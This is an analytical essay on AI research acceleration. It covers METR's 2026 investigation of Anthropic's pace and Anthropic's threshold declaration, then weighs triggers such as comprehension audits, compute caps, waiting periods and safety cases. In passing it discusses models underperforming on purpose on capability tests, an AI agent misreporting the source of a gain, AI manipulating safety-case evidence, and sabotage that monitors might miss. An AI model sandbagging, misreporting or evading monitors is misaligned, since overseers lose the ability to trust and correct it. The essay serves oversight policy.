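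A developer whose models improve slowly may still have a very capable one. If one company's best model scores 170 and improves by 15 points a year, while another's scores 130 and has sped up from 15 points a year to 45, only the second has accelerated. But its model is still 40 points behind and, at these rates, would take 16 months to catch up. A policy based only on acceleration would put the stricter safeguards on the weaker model.

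The rate of progress can also fall while models built during the faster period stay in use. Three months at ten times the old pace would add 37.5 points, as much as two and a half years at the old pace. If the pace then returned to normal, the acceleration would fall back to 1, but the company would still have the models. Any safeguards added because of the rate would have to stay in place until the company had assessed those models.

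### Five times and ten times

Thresholds at 5x and 10x could sensibly determine how often a company assesses its models. If it wants a full assessment every 7.5 points, which is half a year of progress at the old pace, the schedule follows from the rate:

| Pace | Time between assessments | Points gained in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | 7.5 |
| 2x | 3 months | 15 |
| 5x | 5 weeks | 37.5 |
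| 10x | Under 3 weeks | 75 |

Unlike a higher chess rating or puzzle difficulty, a higher rate of progress calls for a specific change in what the company does. The company could promise to slow down whenever it can't complete an assessment in time. This promise would soon matter, because METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. In that time, a company progressing at ten times the old pace would gain 32 points, which used to take more than two years.

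Safeguards that take a long time to build are harder to tie to a high rate of progress. If a company started a six-month security project when it reached 10x and continued at that rate, its models would gain 75 points before the project was finished. It would have to finish the project before reaching 10x and reserve the threshold for steps that take effect immediately, such as stopping a training run or limiting computing power for experiments. A 10x threshold could therefore be used to limit the rate of progress, but the company couldn't use the rate alone to decide how strong its security should be, because that depends on what its models can do.

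The index might also fail at such speeds. A benchmark with a useful range of 30 points lasts two years if models gain 15 points a year, but only ten weeks if they gain 150. Test makers would have to replace benchmarks ten times as often, increasingly with problems that no expert can solve. If they fell behind, the measured rate would drop even though the models were improving as quickly as before.

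## The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and the threshold it declared met

In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In November, it declared the threshold met. Between the two statements, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

Anthropic made the August statement in its second risk report, a 186-page document. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" and raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings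 from "very low" to "low".

In May, METR concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that the company had begun arranging the METR investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

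From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up AI had caused, and whether anything would soon stop it. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, headcounts, internal surveys, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. According to the passages of METR's report that thezvi quotes, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

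NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR explains in its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that its researchers had thought a marked speed-up would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as the easy gains run out and because progress depends on growing computing power. To overcome both, a company would probably have to increase some other input a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR had thought it unlikely.

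The company kept training new models during the investigation. According to The Indian Express, its unreleased Model 3 finished training only in August or September, and its unreleased Model 4 only in September or October. The newest model at the start of an investigation may therefore be outdated by the time the investigation ends.

### The findings of 5 November

METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

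If we treat 1.9 as the middle of a range of possible values and the interval as its spread, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio was above two, so the measurement alone wasn't enough to determine whether the pace had doubled.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects uncertainty about whether the index measured the right abilities and whether the earlier period was a fair comparison, as well as the scatter of scores around a line. METR's staff disagreed, and they limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal.

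METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

In a second report, which reviewed the August risk report, METR concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models up to July was low, but that the company had plausibly already crossed the acceleration threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning that dangerous abilities may arrive quickly, and the warning can be justified before any model has those abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR went slightly further after reading her colleagues' investigation and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold looked to have been crossed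 already.

### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes, the most obvious being computing power. Anthropic was using much more of it, but its use had been growing for years, and steady growth would produce steady progress. For computing power to speed up progress, the amount used for training would have to grow faster than before, and METR was confident that this had not caused the speed-up. That counts against Todd's suggestion that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the gains of Claude Mythos Preview, at least as an explanation for the whole year.

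METR then considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. Rodriguez reports that these could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year on the index and a breakthrough adds another 15. Growth doubles to 30 points that year, then falls back to 15 the next year unless another breakthrough follows. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since.

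This reasoning is more convincing for a single breakthrough than for hiring. New researchers keep working after the year they join, so a company that doubled its staff could progress faster for several years. METR had Anthropic's headcounts and could check whether hiring had been large enough to matter, but outsiders can't. There may also be other causes that nobody thought to rule out.

METR also had some direct evidence. In surveys and interviews, including the polls that averaged 12x, staff described dramatic gains from AI. METR considered their answers consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. It was told that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous contributions were still small. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a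 model.

Anthropic therefore still needed its research staff, even though the pace of progress had roughly doubled. A threshold based only on replacing researchers would have given no warning, as METR had cautioned in May.

The figure of 80 percent is less precise than it looks, even as a definition. If AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast and other causes make it 1.25 times as fast, together they double the pace. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.25 times the original, so AI seems to account for 75 percent of the increase. Without the other causes, it would have been 1.6 times, so they seem to account for 40 percent. The two shares add up to 115 percent because each cause makes the other more effective.

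### Why Anthropic and METR could both be right

Anthropic in August and METR in November were comparing the company's pace with different things. Anthropic compared it with research as it would go without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase since then, the other 20 percent would have happened anyway, and the present pace is less impressive when compared with research without AI:

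| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, but only 1.7 times as fast as they would have without AI. For AI to have doubled the pace, the models would have had to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its pace could therefore have been correct even if the pace had doubled. The comparison isn't exact, since AI already helped somewhat between 2024 and 2025, which would make the true speed-up due to AI larger.

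This matters because Anthropic's policy requires progress to be double the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions. If that means the rate its present staff could achieve without AI, METR's central estimate falls short. If it means a continuation of the old trend, the estimate is right at the threshold. The second reading seems more likely, because the policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. That requirement would be pointless on the first reading, since AI would account for all of the doubling. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold still depends on which reading is used, and this leaves a great deal to judgement.

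### Doubts about the slope

METR listed several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. Growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline period, may have been unusually slow. If the company could normally have gained 20 points a year but gained only 15 a year in that period, a later pace of 28.5 points would be 1.9 times the measured baseline but only 1.4 times the normal rate. The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose results can be checked. A company could improve quickly at those while making ordinary progress on the open-ended research that Claude agents failed at in the shadow evaluations. METR might also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

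The date at which the line becomes steeper raises a further doubt. An analyst who chooses October 2025 because scores rise faster after it will tend to find a larger acceleration than one who fixed the date in advance, and a confidence interval calculated for a fixed date doesn't include this uncertainty. Simulations by Ho and colleagues often detected accelerations that weren't there, so this can be a serious problem. It is less of a worry here than it was for Mythos Preview in April, because METR had a year of later scores.

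The estimate also depends partly on unreleased models, and outsiders can't check it because they can't run all of them. The earlier, lower figure of about 1.7, which left out the newest of these models, would still be a large acceleration.

METR might equally have underestimated the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. An average can also hide a rising pace. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily from 1 times the old rate in October 2025 to 2.8 times in October 2026, the average over the year would still be 1.9. A company that has settled at 1.9 needs very different safeguards from one that has reached 2.8 and is still accelerating, but both could have the same average slope.

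So the evidence for a substantial acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a particular number. A ratio of 1 is well outside METR's confidence interval, but 2, the ratio on which Anthropic's duties depend, is near the middle.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

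The public version still contains the 1.9x estimate, METR's overall judgement and a table of the evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It leaves out the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, and a detailed description of the data METR saw. According to NDTV, the redactions also limited how METR could report more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

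As a result, outsiders can examine the argument that progress has sped up, but they mostly have to trust METR about why it sped up and whether it will continue. Those questions are more important for safety, and published research is weakest on them. Whitfill and Wu, for example, could not determine from public data whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back automated research. METR saw much better data on this question, but other researchers can't use them.

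METR said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another team with the same evidence might have settled on 40 percent instead of 80. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

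McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would also help companies that wanted to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument about risk is reasonable for a description of a training method. It applies less clearly to a number such as AI's share of the speed-up, although a competitor could use even that to decide where to invest. Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping such information secret, so its own judgement about what is too dangerous to publish isn't enough to show that the redactions were justified.

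Others could check the evidence even if it isn't published. A government body could read the full report without passing it to competitors. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed.

Anthropic adopted better terms for a separate arrangement in October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This right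 to question redactions would have helped readers of the November report, because METR could have told them which ones it considered unjustified.

### Conflicting answers in November

Anthropic's position changed within days. In early November, it amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to warn that it might soon reach the acceleration threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company said it was still evaluating the data and had not identified any current model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

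On 9 November, four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model did not trigger "Autonomy Threat Model 2", its name for the danger from accelerated AI research. A day later, it amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met. Zinner and Beacon Bot quote Anthropic's explanation that the decision was based on the overall pace of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

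The answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things:

| Date in November | Statement | Subject | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | First prospectus amendment | Current models | Not identified so far |
| 5 | Cotra of METR | Pace of the whole company | Apparently |
| 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Use of one model | No |
| 10 | Second prospectus amendment | Overall pace and future models | Yes |

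In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi strongly objects to Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, arguing that the company could not confidently deny the acceleration so soon after METR's report. Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's estimate included Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. But thezvi considers the models reasonably close in capability, so these differences are a weak basis for a confident denial.

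Assessing one model at a time can also miss a gradual acceleration. Suppose each of four successive models makes research 25 percent faster than the one before. The company's pace rises to 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and then 2.44 times its pace without AI. The fourth model takes the company past the threshold of a doubling, but an assessor who compares each model only with the previous one will find a 25 percent increase every time and never report the crossing. The assessor has to compare each model with research without AI, or assess the whole company.

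Thezvi also complains that Anthropic decides these matters largely by feel. The company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up and judges whether they have gone up enough. He thinks it usually decides well, and he agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of Anthropic's two biology thresholds, but he wants the company to state which number would have changed its mind. The same request applies to AI research, where no test score separated the model that supposedly fell short of the threshold on 9 November from the future models that led Anthropic to declare it met on 10 November.

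### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's policy allows this kind of decision, since it covers a doubling that the company "observes or expects". Forecasts are worth including because measurements of the rate arrive late and better security can take months to build.

However, a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Any company with an accelerating trend will expect to double its pace eventually, so the company would have to state how soon and how likely the doubling must be for the threshold to count as met. For example, it could promise to act once it saw at least a 50 percent chance of a doubling within six months. An outside evaluator could make the same forecast, and people could later compare both forecasts with what happened.

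METR's public report contained little that was new to Anthropic, which had already received the full version to redact. The change from "may soon" to "met" therefore probably came more from how Anthropic weighed its evidence than from a sudden discovery.

The circumstances also make the timing hard to interpret. Anthropic made its declaration while offering shares worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company that conceals a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, which is a reason to declare a threshold met early. Investors may also like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research. But the declaration could also bring costly obligations and political attention. Nobody outside the company can tell how much these incentives, which are unrelated to what the models can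 do, affected the timing.

### What changed once the threshold was met

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned that by this point it would have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happened in its own AI development. Both safeguards fit the danger reasonably well, because a stolen model that can speed up AI research would give the thief the same advantage, and monitoring matters more as AI does more of the work that people used to see for themselves.

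Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down or stop. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists a critic's complaint that version 3 of the company's policy abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, but he was asking for a voluntary change, and the threshold does not make it mandatory for Anthropic.

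No higher threshold took effect either. The conditions for accelerating research and for replacing the whole research staff share the last row of Anthropic's table, and either is enough, so meeting the first left no separate threshold for the second. If Anthropic's pace went from twice the old rate to ten times, or if Claude became able to do all the work of Anthropic's researchers, the company would cross no further threshold in that table. It would have to notice the change through its regular risk assessments and decide on additional safeguards without a threshold that required them.

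Anthropic may also limit how much of the work of building frontier models it hands over to AI, regardless of the AI's test scores. According to UA.News, the company said in the early November amendment that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models with full autonomy and without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering a policy change to keep the development of such models under human control.

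## Triggers based on human understanding, inputs and safety cases

A rule that people must keep control of AI development would apply however capable the AI became, so a developer could follow it without a test that works above expert level. Several proposals from 2026 share this advantage. They would stop or slow a developer if its staff no longer understood their own research, it had used up its computing power allowance, or it couldn't make a convincing argument that continuing is safe.

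### An oral exam for researchers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the staff of AI companies instead of the AI. The paper points out that no one can tell from figures such as AI's share of the work how much automation is too much. Human understanding offers a more natural limit, because a person who approves work they don't understand isn't really overseeing it.

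Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a change to a training method or an experiment and its conclusions. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents carried it out. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Outside experts learn how the company works, follow its research and choose contributions to audit, some of them at random.
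2. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but they must answer the questions themselves.
4. The team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one member can answer the auditors' questions. Staff need a thorough grasp of the design, the software and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.
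5. If the team fails, it pauses the work and the company holds back every system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has caught up. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's right to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

A few random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If staff can't explain a quarter of their contributions, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they can't explain 5 percent, 17 audits have a 42 percent chance of finding none, and auditors would need 90 for a 99 percent chance of finding one. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find the one contribution that matters most, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors pick suspicious cases.

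No company has tried the method. A pilot with 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, which is a small effort for a leading AI company.

### Evidence that people are reading less closely

Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub to find out whether human review is already declining. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the later period. Human reviewers wrote 46 percent as many comments per thousand lines as before on code with no detected AI use, and 36 percent as many on code with signs of AI use.

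If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 36 to 46 percent as many comments per line, the total number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. This rough calculation suggests that reviewers were working about as hard as before but had far more code to cover.

Other figures are less alarming. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. However, accounts that used automation tools to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter got much less review. Comments measure attention rather than understanding, and there may be fewer of them because the code is wordier or contains fewer mistakes. Open-source projects may also differ from the private research that the audits are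 meant for.

The paper cites more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who learned without it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

### A good explanation can be wrong

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new way of ordering the training data improved a model, when the improvement actually came from test answers that had leaked into the data. The team can fluently describe the new ordering, the experiment and the result because the agent explained all three. The auditors prepared from the same records, perhaps with AI help, so they would probably pass the team because its explanation matches everything they have read.

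Under the grading rules, a seriously incorrect answer is grounds for failure, but somebody has to notice the error. A mistake in scientific judgement doesn't count as a failure, and the auditors only mention it in their recommendations. That is fair to the staff, since good researchers are often wrong. But a pass then shows that the staff have a coherent account of the work, which may still be false.

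Cramming is an easier problem, because short notice limits it and the auditors can depart from their agenda. In one of the paper's two invented examples, a team describes its system's overall design well and fails only on a follow-up question. Auditors could catch a fluent but false account by asking the team to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. If the team in the example predicted that restoring the old ordering would remove the improvement, a rerun would prove them wrong. Such experiments would take more resources than a meeting, and a wrong explanation can still predict the next result correctly.

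The audit applies the same standard at every level of AI ability. As AI research becomes harder to follow, more teams will fail even if the rule stays the same, and once AI makes discoveries that no person can explain, every team should fail. The audit therefore sets a single stopping point at the limit of human understanding, with penalties that get heavier but no higher levels beyond it. Part of the standard could also fall if the whole industry comes to understand the internals of models less well, because staff need to understand them only as well as the rest of the industry does.

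### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than human understanding. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why computing power appealed to regulators. While companies improved their models mainly through larger training runs, they needed scarce chips and energy that a government could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted how good the model would be. Size becomes a worse predictor as companies find other ways to improve models.

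AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the US government regulate how companies divide their computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Exceeding that 5 percent would be the trigger, and auditors with wide access inside the companies would check whether it had happened.

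Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of the work in the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be giving that research to its competitors. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise work for customers could also serve as research.

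Better algorithms gradually undo a fixed limit. If a company cuts its capabilities research from 50 percent of its computing power to 5 percent, it has a tenth of what it had before. The table shows how long it would take to get as much out of the smaller share, if algorithms and total computing power each improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's own example:

| Limit and conditions | Yearly gain within the limit | Time to undo the cut |
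|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of computing power | 3 times | 25 months |
| Fixed share of a growing total | 9 times | 13 months |
| Fixed share, and algorithms improve twice as fast | 27 times | 8 months |

These times are probably too short, because a company with less computing power for experiments would also discover better algorithms more slowly. But the limit weakens fastest when AI speeds up research, which is when it matters most.

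The government could tighten the limit in steps, from 5 percent to 2 percent and then to zero, which would amount to a pause. These steps are easy to define, but the amount of computing power doesn't show when to take the next one. AI Futures Project recommends adjusting the shares according to measured capability, perhaps with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The government would then need the capability measurements that the limit seemed to make unnecessary, and companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on them. Auditors might detect this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

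### Waiting before a model builds its successor

A waiting period limits how soon a company can use a new model for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests nine months from the end of training.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reached a similar idea in stages. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, joint limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he also suggested global discussions of a possible "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made such a limit one of five principles for a law.

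According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day version for itself.

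If each model has to wait before it helps to build the next, the wait also limits how many times a year this cycle can happen:

| Rule | Wait | Most cycles a year | Lead of newest model at 15 points a year | Lead at 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 14 days | 26 | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 4 points | 25 to 37 points |
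| AI Futures Project's | 9 months | About 1.3 | 11 points | 113 points |

The last two columns show the newest model's lead, in index points, over the model doing the research if the company kept up the stated pace. The gap widens automatically when progress is fast. AI Futures Project uses this to appeal to sceptics, because someone who doesn't expect runaway progress should expect the rule to be a small burden. Anthropic's two weeks would barely hold back a company that takes months to build each model.

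The rule needs a date and a comparison between two models. Such comparisons still work above human level, which is an advantage over thresholds that describe an ability. But auditors would have to decide when using a model counts as AI research. The company could also keep making progress with an older model that is already good enough, or make larger improvements in each cycle.

The "capability checkpoints" in Amodei's September essay measure capability, although Bodkin and colleagues group them with caps on computing power as limits on inputs. Diario TI reports that in November, Amodei preferred not to cap computing power but to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. An agency would choose the levels, and he gave no values. Above expert level, the agency would have the same trouble defining them as the companies have had.

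*ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* points out that even a pause requires a capability limit. A government could set the limit at the level of today's best model, and either freeze each company where it is or let the others catch up. This also requires only a comparison with an existing model, but it sets a single limit rather than a series of levels.

### Arguing that a system is safe

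A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make this case before continuing, whatever the system scored on any test, whereas under a capability threshold the obligation begins once the developer can no longer show that the model is below a certain level. If a test saturates, the developer still has to make the safety case, with one less piece of evidence to support it.

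Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry. At its threshold for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that:

- no user, including a team backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model;
- no insider, up to and including the chief executive, gains significant help in causing one;
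- the models have not learned dangerous goals, or are for other reasons unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

An argument about misbehaviour can be simple for a weak model, because the model may be unable to do serious harm. Anthropic expects developers of stronger models to rely on safeguards such as monitoring, code review and tight limits on what a model can access, along with evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. It thinks outside bodies should decide which arguments are good enough, since companies may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment means.

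The argument still depends on evidence about a system that people can't fully assess. If testers stage 300 sabotage attempts and the monitoring software catches every one, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the software misses fewer than 1 percent of real attempts, provided those resemble the staged ones. But people or weaker models design the staged attempts, and a model that outperforms every expert might try something none of them thought of. More tests of the same kind would narrow the estimate without making it more relevant to such an attempt.

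Once AI does much of the research, it may also do much of the analysis behind the safety case. Anthropic says developers should then consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. Checking for this requires people who understand the analysis, which is a good reason to run comprehension audits on the safety case itself. According to Bodkin and colleagues, researchers have sketched a safety case that relies on controls around a powerful, possibly misaligned model to justify deploying it, but nobody has demonstrated one.

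### A limit on risk

AI Futures Project would express safety cases as a numerical risk estimate. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that a company creates over a future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The company might have to stay below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

The 1 percent monthly risk is an illustration, based on three leading companies, a dangerous period that would last 18 months at full speed, and a total risk of about 40 percent. That total is roughly right, since three companies that each run an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months have about a 42 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. AI Futures Project admits that this risk is enormous compared with aviation, where US regulators allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight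 hours. It chose 40 percent as the total risk the US might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed.

A monthly limit also allows more total risk when development takes longer. If caution extends the same period to 36 months and the companies use their full allowance, the total risk rises to 66 percent. To prevent this, the government would need to lower the monthly limit as development slowed, or set a limit for the whole period.

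The average can also hide large disagreements. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the average is 3.7 percent and the company has to stop, although two of the three consider the risk within the limit. There is no record of past catastrophes by which to judge which assessor is most accurate.

Despite this, a limit on risk comes closest to working at every level of ability. The same 1 percent limit would apply whether a model was slightly or vastly better than the best researcher, but the vastly better model would need a much stronger argument. Regulators wouldn't need a series of capability levels, although AI Futures Project would like separate limits for different degrees of harm. Companies would also get credit for precautions that don't count under a speed limit. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor could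 withdraw that model instead of only slowing down.

All of this would depend on the quality of the judges. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts they will work. He thinks a company could easily write one that satisfies the rules but isn't candid, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. He also complains that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised.

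AI Futures Project shares some of these worries. Companies would pressure the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse in this way, because it applies equally to every leading company and violations are easier to prove.

### Binding too early or too late

Rules that ignore capability can stop harmless work and let dangerous work through:

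| Trigger | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Failed comprehension audit | Staff can't explain a harmless improvement | Staff fully understand a change that makes research ten times faster |
| Limit on computing power | Models are still far from dangerous | Better algorithms have made the permitted amount sufficient |
| Waiting period | The new model adds little risk | An older model can already do the research |
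| Safety case | Assessors demand evidence that nobody could provide | Assessors accept a convincing argument that is wrong |

AI Futures Project partly accepts this objection. A constant limit on computing power would add most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research. This is one reason the project prefers a well-run limit on risk. Critics of Amodei's proposals worry more that rules will take effect too late. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts think his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. It also reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

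The best reply to the charge of acting too early is that waiting for a clear capability signal is also dangerous. AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than their AI. But AI might pass more dangerous points before everyone agreed that this one had arrived. Anthropic's determination in November came days after the company had said only that it might soon reach the threshold, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

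Early limits also use up time that a later correction can't recover. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, so months spent on slowing weak models might not be available for slowing strong ones. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but they all support trying moderate ones so that auditors and companies learn how to run them. Bodkin and colleagues likewise propose a first trial of their audits in which a failed audit wouldn't stop any work.
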